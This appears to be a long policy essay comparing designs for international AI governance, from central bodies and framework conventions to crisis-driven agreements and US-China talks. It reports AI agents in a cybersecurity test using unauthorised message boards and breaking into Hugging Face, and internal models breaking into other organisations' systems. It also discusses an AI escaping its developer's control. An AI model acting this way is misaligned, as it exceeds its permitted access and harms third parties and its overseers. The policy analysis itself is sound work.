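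None of the seven models is mainly for settling disputes. Suppose American inspectors believe a Chinese data centre trained a banned model, and China says the chips were only running maintenance tests. A tribunal would need the inspectors' records, judges who understood them, and the power to rule without either country's consent. Powerful states may later regret granting that power, as the United States did before it disabled the WTO's appeals body.

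An emergency body could start with less, such as a rule modelled on the 1986 convention that requires states to give early notice of nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. An AI version would have to settle the details that the US-China incident channel leaves open. Maas and Villalobos point out that even then, a response may come too late if a dangerous system is already in use.

Sharing benefits and doing joint research cost more. An institution can share benefits unconditionally or attach conditions, as the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank does. Access to powerful AI would probably need conditions too. One proposal for a "CERN for AI" calls for at least 100,000 advanced chips, which would cost about $3 billion at the 2025 price of an H100. Another proposal would make a joint laboratory the only place that could develop the most advanced AI. This would end the race between developers,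 but governments would have to agree on who controlled the laboratory.

### One central body or many?

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, use the history of other treaties to compare a single umbrella organisation with a patchwork of separate ones. They weigh six considerations:

| Consideration | Which design it favours | Historical example |
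|---|---|---|
| Political power | One body | WTO rules carry so much weight that negotiators of environmental treaties avoid measures that affect trade |
| Cost and participation | One body | Overlapping environmental treaties force governments to pay for many meetings and reports |
| Speed and flexibility | Many bodies | The Kyoto Protocol took three years to negotiate and eight more to enter into force |
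| Wide membership or strict rules | Many bodies | Negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join without a Senate vote |
| Forum shopping | Either | Rich countries moved talks on intellectual property to bodies they preferred, but campaigners won a ban on landmines by leaving a stalled forum |
| Policy coordination | Either | The Montreal Protocol encouraged substitute chemicals that warm the climate, but separate trade agreements gradually came together in the WTO |

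Cihon and colleagues did not choose between a central body and a patchwork of institutions, because the better option depends on the details. A powerful, adaptable central body with a manageable set of tasks could work well. A badly designed one could be "a fate worse than fragmentation", since it would be hard to reform and might block better alternatives. They expected the patchwork to continue, and advised governments to monitor whether its institutions contradicted each other, cooperated and filled gaps. Since then, these institutions seem to have coordinated fairly well without a central body on tasks that require little of states, such as joint testing, but not on enforcement.

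Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues defend the patchwork in *Network architecture for global AI policy* (2025). They want a "network of networks" that works somewhat like the internet, where traffic can take another route if one part fails. Several groups could try different rules at the same time, and others could copy the ones that worked. Their main example is the G7, which began work on advanced AI within months of ChatGPT's release and adopted a code of conduct in late 2023. Another 49 governments later supported the code, and the OECD developed a way for companies to report how they were following it.

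This was quick for diplomacy, but the code is voluntary, so its spread is weak evidence of how a network would handle a rule that companies wanted to avoid. Kerry and colleagues also acknowledge that the internet's open design helped harmful content spread and left security problems for engineers to fix later. Brookings, which published the article, discloses that Meta and Microsoft are donors. The argument may still be right, but large companies can send staff to dozens of forums more easily than small states or charities can.

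*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) supports the network idea with Elinor Ostrom's research on communities that managed water and fisheries without a single authority. It also concedes that AI initiatives have limited staff and that no central body can coordinate them. Ostrom's examples are a better guide to maintaining shared standards than to policing secret training runs, because neighbours who fish the same waters can often see who is breaking the rules.

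Klein and Patrick expect a regime complex, which is also decentralised, but they are more worried about rivalry within it. In their view, different bodies can work on several problems at once, each can have the members it needs, and governments can make progress without a treaty. But nobody is in charge, so efforts may overlap or leave gaps, and a government that dislikes one body can start another. China's proposed organisation, which *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) places within the AI regime complex, would give countries a forum without American leadership. To limit these problems, Klein and Patrick recommend shared principles and wider membership on some issues.

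### Changing a threshold within weeks

Safety thresholds are a good test of these designs because they go out of date quickly. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites one proposal to review compute thresholds at least once a year and another to revise them as often as every couple of months.

Suppose testers find in early March that a new training method lets models below the threshold help with biological weapons, and governments want to cut the threshold tenfold by the end of April.

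**A central body** could do this if its members had already given a technical committee the power to act. The committee could confirm the finding in two weeks and give companies 30 days' notice. If every member had to agree, a single government could block the decision.

A network of institutes would probably confirm the finding fastest, because several could repeat the test at once. But each government would then have to change its own rules, and developers in the slowest country could carry on as before in the meantime. The EU's AI Act lets officials revise its threshold without a new law, whereas the American testing body cannot impose a threshold.

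In a **regime complex**, the few governments whose companies train such models could make a separate deal, perhaps within days if they all wanted it. But other bodies might keep the old threshold, and a company could follow whichever threshold suited it.

The test suggests that power granted in advance matters more than the number of bodies. It also favours a mixed arrangement, in which one organisation is in charge of the threshold and inspections while others handle research, standards and benefits. Cihon and colleagues allow for this, since their central body could be limited to compute or a few high-risk uses.

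### Two ways to write the treaty

A framework convention is a treaty that sets general aims and duties and leaves the details to later agreements, called protocols. Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, think this may be the most practical way to govern AI. Countries that disagree about particular rules could still join one treaty, and negotiators could write the detailed rules once they knew more about the technology.

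The usual weakness of framework conventions is delay. The Kyoto Protocol entered into force 11 years after the UN climate convention did, and the Paris Agreement 22 years after. Protocols to the biodiversity convention took 10 and 21 years. The ozone treaties were the exception, taking effect only four months apart. If the compute needed for a given AI ability keeps falling tenfold every two years, it would fall about 300,000-fold during an 11-year wait.

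Villalobos and Maas therefore propose a hybrid. The convention would include specific duties wherever states already agree, perhaps including a ban on some of the most dangerous systems, and an institution would start verifying compliance immediately. The convention would also list the protocols that members had to negotiate, possibly with deadlines, and could make access to markets depend on compliance. These changes would help, but members could negotiate as required and still fail to agree. As evidence of common ground, Villalobos and Maas cite UN resolutions calling for "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, but governments can accept that wording and still reject any particular ban.

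A framework convention lets states consent in stages, because each protocol binds only the states that ratify it. The United States or China could join the convention but stay out of a protocol that limits AI training.

Scholefield and colleagues want strict duties from the start. Their conditional AI safety treaty would work roughly like this:

1. National AI safety institutes set a compute threshold and revise it when necessary.
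2. Public testers with access to a model's inner workings examine any model above the threshold while the developer is still training it. Other auditors, who could be private, check the developer's security and management.
3. If the institutes find the risk unacceptable, the member states make sure that development stops.

The proposal's summary gives the network of institutes "authority to pause development", but its detailed terms leave enforcement to governments. States would therefore agree once, in advance, to act on findings they could not predict. This would be much faster than negotiating a protocol but would require far more trust.

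The conditional treaty also relies heavily on the tests. Scholefield and colleagues report the British institute's view that tests cannot yet certify a system as safe. A worrying result also does not prove that a model is dangerous, because a model that answers hard biology questions may still be unable to help a beginner build a weapon. Researchers disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. Regulators may act too late if they have to show that a model is dangerous. But if developers have to show that it is safe, they may be unable to do so for any advanced model, and the treaty would then be close to a ban.

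Another difficulty is deciding whose finding counts. An institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country, so other institutes would have to accept its results. If the American institute cleared an American model that Chinese experts thought too dangerous, the proposal has no rule for settling the disagreement. China also had no official national institute when Scholefield and colleagues wrote, although five Chinese organisations together did similar work.

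The two designs could be combined. A framework convention could make testing above a threshold one of its first specific duties and leave less urgent subjects to protocols. The United States and China would still have to decide whether to be bound by the institutes' findings.

### Does broad representation help?

Many states have had no part in writing the existing rules. The United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* looked at seven prominent AI initiatives from outside the UN and found that seven countries were in all of them, while 118, mostly in the Global South, were in none. The 118 is the more informative number, because one of the initiatives was a G7 statement, so at most seven countries could have been in all of them. The count also leaves out UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions. According to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, over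 100 countries had no meaningful voice in AI governance.

Leaving countries out of negotiations can reduce participation later. The Council of Europe negotiated the main treaty on cybercrime, which opened for signature in 2001. Villalobos and Maas note that India has never joined and that Brazil did not join until 2022, partly because neither had helped to write it. Breitmeier and colleagues' finding that legitimacy helps explain compliance with environmental regimes is consistent with this. Even when invited, however, countries without AI specialists or money for travel may have no influence.

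Broad representation can also slow decisions. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on tariff cuts of 26%. In the talks that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on cuts of 38%. But the later talks also covered harder subjects.

Whether an institution needs legitimacy to be effective probably depends on its task. Legitimacy matters less at first for a limit on frontier training than for common rules, because few of the 118 countries could break such a limit.

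An organisation can also give all its members a voice without requiring them all to approve every decision. At the IAEA, all members meet once a year in a general conference, while a smaller Board of Governors provides continuous oversight. An AI body could let every member vote on its aims, its budget and how it shares benefits, and leave urgent changes to a board that included developing countries.

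### Who would build them?

In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, Chesterman (2026) thinks that designs like these often leave out the hardest question, which is who has both the power and the motive to build them. The essay reviews *Architectures of Global AI Governance*, a 2025 book by Maas, who also co-wrote the literature review, the study of centralisation and the proposal for a framework convention. Chesterman found more than 400 uses of the word "we" in the book, and objects that explaining why "we" need global governance does not explain why the states and companies that hold power would create it.

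Maas addresses a different question in his book, which examines how AI changes society, how it disrupts existing law, and how overlapping institutions affect each other. He rejects the pessimistic view that AI is either too uncertain or too inevitable for people to govern. He deliberately offers no single blueprint, because the technology and people's goals will change, and he sees some value in a patchwork of institutions that can experiment and learn from each other. Chesterman finds the book's discussion of corporate influence too brief, but credits the book with bringing together separate debates about civilian, military and advanced AI.

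Comparing designs before anyone has agreed to build an institution may help governments choose better, but Chesterman is right that a good design does not give them a reason to adopt it. At a UN summit in 2024, member states had little interest in an ambitious new AI body and even less money for one. They promised to bring their own digital laws into line with international law, but only "called on" technology companies to respect human rights.

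Chesterman emphasises the power of those companies, which decide what to build, how quickly, and with what safeguards. States can still overrule them, as the American order against Anthropic showed in June 2026. The main obstacle for now seems to be a lack of motive among states that have the means. Many smaller states want a strong international body but lack the chips and money to create one. The United States has both, but its government has rejected centralised international control of AI. Chesterman's earlier proposal for an International Artificial Intelligence Agency faces the same problem.

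A network of safety institutes faces fewer obstacles, because several governments already fund the institutes, and the institutes' staff already work together. To turn the network into the body that Scholefield and colleagues describe, those governments would have to give the institutes' findings legal force. The United States has not done this even for its own institute.

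## Does agreement have to wait for a crisis?

If states have the means to govern AI but lack the motive, a disaster might provide it. Some researchers think little else will. Others would start with modest exchanges between rivals and ask for more as trust grows. Still others think governments have to set limits before the danger arrives, because they may not get a second chance.

### Why some researchers expect a crisis

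*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), argues that a lasting system may emerge only when inaction is clearly worse for governments than coordination. For now, they think, the United States gains little from a treaty because it can regulate its companies at home at any time. They expect governments that prepare for a crisis to have more influence over the rules that follow, though they do not want one to happen.

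Anton Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, reached a similar conclusion a year earlier, for three reasons:

- **Incentives.** The United States wants concessions from other countries on trade or military bases, but doesn't need them to do anything about AI. Countries that joined a Chinese effort would risk losing American chips and models. Most others have little to bargain with.
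- **Beliefs.** Governments disagree about how much AI matters. When the United States sorted countries into three tiers for access to chips, few bargained hard over their place, which Leicht takes as a sign that their diplomats had not understood the stakes.
- **Speed.** Each time governments learn more about AI, they may reopen what they have already agreed. The EU's AI Act began as technical product regulation and almost failed when AI became important enough for heads of government to get involved.

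Leicht therefore expects leaders to make narrow deals in a hurry, and wants researchers to keep simple proposals ready for them. Leaders should be able to adopt one part of a proposal without the rest.

The essay appeared on Leicht's blog, *Threading the Needle*, on 31 March 2025, before any of the 2026 summits between Trump and Xi. Its prediction that Washington would accept little beyond bilateral deals has held up well. But the United States did come to want something from another country on AI. By September 2026 it was asking China to exchange warnings about incidents.

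Neither work shows that a crisis is necessary. Wilkinson and colleagues study three crises in detail, which can help explain why some lead to better rules than others but can't show whether states would have agreed without one. In 1967, states did agree to ban nuclear weapons in orbit before anyone had stationed them there. Leicht's idea of reactive governance is so broad that almost any agreement would fit it. It includes the Iran nuclear deal, which was meant to stop Iran from building a bomb it did not yet have.

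### When crises have led to agreements

Wilkinson and colleagues think a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules when its cause is clear, it harms all the major powers about equally, and people trust the relevant experts. It also helps if an institution already exists to coordinate the response.

| Crisis | Cause | Who suffered | Existing institutions | International result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
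| Chernobyl, 1986 | Clear once the Soviet government admitted the accident | Many European countries | The IAEA | Two binding conventions within five months |
| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | Fairly clear | All major economies | Central banks, finance ministries, the G20 | Stricter rules on bank capital and a new monitoring body |
| WannaCry cyberattack, 2017 | A known software flaw | Organisations in about 100 countries | National cyber agencies | Clearer norms but few new rules |
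| COVID-19, from 2019 | Disputed | Every country, but unequally | The World Health Organization, with weak powers | A pandemic agreement in 2025 with little enforcement |

Chernobyl is the standard example of a disaster that led to rapid agreement. It led to two conventions, one on early notice of nuclear accidents and one on help after them, but neither limits how a country builds or runs its reactors.

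The financial crisis had a greater effect, because banks later had to hold more capital against losses. Regulators had already worked together for decades, and every major economy was in trouble at once. Many poorer countries that also suffered had little influence over the new rules.

WannaCry was malicious software that locked people out of their computers and demanded payment. It infected more than 200,000 machines within a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that the response to a narrow technical crisis may be easier to coordinate, since experts can handle much of it informally. But a crisis that experts can handle may also be too small to prompt heads of government to act, which would help explain why WannaCry changed British policy much more than international rules.

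COVID-19 was large enough to get every leader's attention, yet governments blamed each other for it and competed for vaccines. They agreed in December 2021 to negotiate a pandemic treaty but took more than three years to adopt one, by which time much of the urgency had gone.

The best precedent for a limit between rivals is probably what followed the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline the following June and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests in August. They had been negotiating a test ban since 1958, so the crisis gave new momentum to talks already under way.

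### What followed Mythos and the Hugging Face break-in

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found previously unknown flaws in software, and that it would not release the model to the public. It gave selected organisations access so they could repair their systems. MacCarthy and Schonander report that the programme grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries. None of the organisations was Chinese, and Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

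Just over five weeks later, the United States and China were discussing AI at the Beijing summit, and there is good evidence that Mythos helped bring this about. According to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), officials said that shared alarm over the model had prompted quiet discussions of an emergency channel. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had urged the incoming Trump team to continue the Geneva talks but found little interest. The article quotes him as saying that this had "all changed in the past few weeks."

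The subject of the talks also fits this explanation. Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that Bessent planned a protocol to keep the most powerful models away from dangerous non-state groups. But the presidents were going to meet anyway, and China had itself suggested a formal dialogue, according to Republic World's *Trump–Xi Summit Puts AI Rivalry in Spotlight Amid Mythos Model Shockwaves*. Mythos was probably a major cause of the talks, though not the only one.

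In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test used unauthorised message boards and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", as Muncaster (2026) reported in *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a "Warning Shot" to the World*. Anthropic also disclosed that its internal models had broken into other organisations' systems. According to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), both companies paused training new models, then largely resumed after strengthening their safeguards. State attorneys general opened investigations into OpenAI, and some members of Congress demanded hearings.

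The break-in's effect on diplomacy is less clear. The two governments announced their incident channel two months later, but officials had already been discussing an emergency channel in May. The break-in may have widened the channel's purpose. In May Bessent talked about non-state groups, but by September the United States was proposing that each country notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Such incidents could include a system escaping by accident as well as criminals obtaining one.

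The September summit also produced a plan to improve crisis communications between the two armed forces, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports. The AI channel may therefore be partly the result of a general effort to stop disputes from escalating.

### Why there were talks but no limits

Unlike the incident channel, a limit would require the United States to risk its lead. On 8 September Bessent rejected a pause because, he said, "the Chinese won't pause". Roytburg reports that Trump wrote on 24 September that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and that this was China's position too. A government has little reason to offer a limit if it expects its rival to refuse.

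The events of 2026 had also done limited and uneven harm, and neither Mythos nor the July break-in had caused serious losses for both governments. Mythos was a warning about what an attacker could do, and companies could respond by repairing their software. The July break-in mainly hurt one company, so American officials could treat it as a matter for investigators and courts. Trump's remark that "our guardrail is the DOJ" (the Department of Justice) fits that approach.

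Neither leader wanted a cap on training, and this was a larger obstacle than a shortage of proposals or experience. A plan for a cap from Scher and colleagues, with detailed terms, had been available since 2025, though governments did have less experience with inspecting data centres than with hotlines.

Alarm about AI can also make rivals more determined to compete. In the games described earlier, an accident favours restraint because it makes catastrophe look worse, while evidence that a model can break into almost anything favours racing because it makes winning look more valuable. Mythos had both effects, and its release to American partners but not Chinese ones left China worried about its own software and financial systems.

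Chinese suspicion of American safety proposals also has historical roots. In *America and China are weighing co-operation and competition*, Tong Zhao, an arms control expert at the Carnegie Endowment, says that Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a country that has better technology. The article traces some of this wariness to the unequal treaties China signed in the 19th century.

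Even people who agree that an incident was serious can draw opposite lessons from it. In September, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the UN Security Council for shared rules. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told the same meeting that closed American models had refused to help his team fight off the attack, so the team had used an open Chinese one. He thought the bigger risk was that a few companies and countries would control AI.

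If the agents had broken into a Chinese bank instead, China would have suffered direct harm. That might have made it more interested in limits, but it might also have suspected a deliberate American attack. A prompt warning, with records that Chinese experts could examine, would make it easier to believe that the break-in was an accident. This is a good reason to have the incident channel working before anyone needs it.

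### Starting with modest exchange

Under the technical exchange that MacCarthy and Schonander proposed for Brookings in July 2026, neither country would promise to change its conduct in return for a promise from the other. Their model is the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. As they describe it, each government had its own reasons to keep humans in control of the weapons, and the two negotiated only when and how to announce their position.

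They think the Geneva talks went badly because the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion turned to politics and trade. Asia Society blamed a lack of technical institutions to support the talks. Both explanations support sending people who understand frontier models, along with officials senior enough to act on what they learn.

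The Center for American Progress, a think tank in Washington, wanted the September talks to go further and ask whether China would consider slowing AI development. It proposed five results:

| Proposal | Position after the September summit |
|---|---|
| A "red phone" for urgent AI safety concerns | Agreed in principle |
| A definition of a "genuine security threat" that would require slower development | No published definition |
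| A working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting | A general AI dialogue, due to meet in November |
| A joint declaration that research on controlling AI should be public | Not in the published terms |
| A joint presidential statement on loss of control and pacing | No such statement |

The two think tanks agree that export controls should not dominate the talks, but disagree about whether trust has to come first. MacCarthy and Schonander would discuss red lines or restrictions on releasing models only after a long period of building confidence. They fear that treating the talks as arms control would mean expecting too much too soon.

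The Center for American Progress thinks self-interest is enough to bring about agreement without a crisis. The Chinese Communist Party wants to stay in power, and a rogue AI that caused chaos across the country could threaten its rule. If the party thinks such a system is most likely to come from an American company, it has a strong reason to ask how the United States will prevent one.

The dates may explain part of the disagreement. MacCarthy and Schonander published their article on 14 July, eight days before Euronews' *'Unprecedented': OpenAI model autonomously hacked another AI company* (2026) reported the Hugging Face break-in. The Center for American Progress could draw on that example, and wanted American officials to open the talks by explaining what had happened and taking questions.

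So far the results look more like the Brookings plan. It has the advantage of being possible under the present leaders, but the exchange has to lead to further steps fairly quickly. UN Today points out that aviation rules developed over decades, while rules for frontier AI have a few years at best. At the rate METR measured, the length of task that AI could complete roughly tripled between the announcements of Mythos and the incident channel.

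Trust may not build steadily either. In 2022 China ended climate discussions because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, had visited Taiwan.

Asking early about slower development seems worth the risk. Before the September talks, a post by China's state broadcaster had called for separating genuine security threats from technological competition. American officials could have begun with that proposal, which should have made the question look less like a trap. If China had refused to discuss the pace of development, the experts could still have exchanged testing methods.

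### Acting before the danger

A limit that follows the first disaster is of little use if that disaster is irreversible. Even without an irreversible disaster, governments may have only a few months to respond, and they have rarely negotiated a serious security treaty that quickly. The Center for American Progress takes a similar view, arguing that not exploring pacing "until it is too late" is the greater risk.

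A simple calculation shows how much depends on speed. Suppose serious warnings occur at random, $a$ times a year on average, and irreversible disasters $b$ times a year. If governments begin negotiating after the first warning and need $T$ years to put an effective limit in place, the chance that they finish before a disaster is

$$\frac{a}{a+b}\,e^{-bT}$$

If warnings come once a year on average, disasters come once every ten years and negotiation takes two years, governments have about a 74% chance of completing an agreement after a warning and before a disaster. If they have prepared enough to finish in six months, the chance rises to 86%. If disasters are three times as likely, the same preparation raises the chance from 42% to 66%, so it helps more when the danger is greater.

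Nobody knows the real rates, and a government that thinks an irreversible disaster is extremely unlikely could reasonably wait. The calculation also assumes that governments negotiate a limit after the first warning, which they did not do after Mythos or the July break-in. If governments act on only half of the warnings, the 74% in the first example falls to 68%.

There is less historical support for agreeing on costly limits before a crisis. The ban on nuclear weapons in orbit was precautionary, but it required states to give up something they did not yet have and perhaps did not badly want. Frontier AI, by contrast, already earns money and has military uses. Governments that act early may also choose the wrong limit. A rule written to stop models from helping with biological weapons, for example, would not necessarily have covered a model that was unusually good at breaking into computers.

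Governments could reduce these problems by agreeing now on a limit that would take effect later. For example, the United States and China might agree to stop training larger models for 90 days if a system escaped its developer's control and disrupted essential services in either country. Neither would have to give up much today, so this should be easier to accept than an immediate cap.

A conditional agreement would still need a clear trigger and inspectors who could start work at once. Even then, a government might deny that the trigger had occurred, or decide that stopping had become too expensive. If the first serious escape was irreversible, the limit would take effect too late. A trigger based on dangerous behaviour in tests would come earlier, but governments could avoid it by not running the tests.

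### What governments can prepare

Much of the preparation is useful whichever view of timing is right:

- **Draft texts.** Wilkinson and colleagues want states to settle the main duties and wording in advance, with separate parts that leaders can match to the crisis. An American-led draft to phase out certain refrigerant gases was ready years before governments adopted the idea in 2016. No disaster was needed in that case, but having a draft saved time when the politics changed.
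- **Definitions.** The Future Society (2026) lists unclear definitions of an AI incident, late detection, and response capacity that exists only on paper among the problems to fix. Governments could settle the definitions without limiting anyone's models.
- **Legal authority.** AI safety institutes could receive emergency powers, with conditions for using them set beforehand and subject to democratic control.
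- **Technical tools.** Developers and governments need reliable ways to shut down a model, contain its effects and distribute software repairs.
- **Contacts.** Scientists and officials who already know each other can share information before their leaders have agreed on a response. Companies would have to take part, because they hold most of the evidence about their own systems.
- **Mediators.** Leicht wants countries that often host or support negotiations, such as Switzerland and Qatar, to learn enough about AI to be useful in a crisis.

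Preparation has its own dangers. Officials could misuse emergency powers, and leaders in a hurry might adopt a draft that does not fit the event. Leicht warns that the Treaty of Versailles came out of a similar setting after the First World War, when political pressure pushed expert advice aside. Regular exercises could expose some mistakes early. For example, American and Chinese staff might rehearse their response to an escape by AI agents and find out whether a warning reached someone who understood it.

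Verification research should start first because it takes the longest. Lawyers could probably draft a short agreement in weeks, but secure monitoring hardware may take years. If a crisis came next year, governments that had prepared only a draft agreement would have to choose a limit they could check with site visits, chip counts and whatever records companies had kept.
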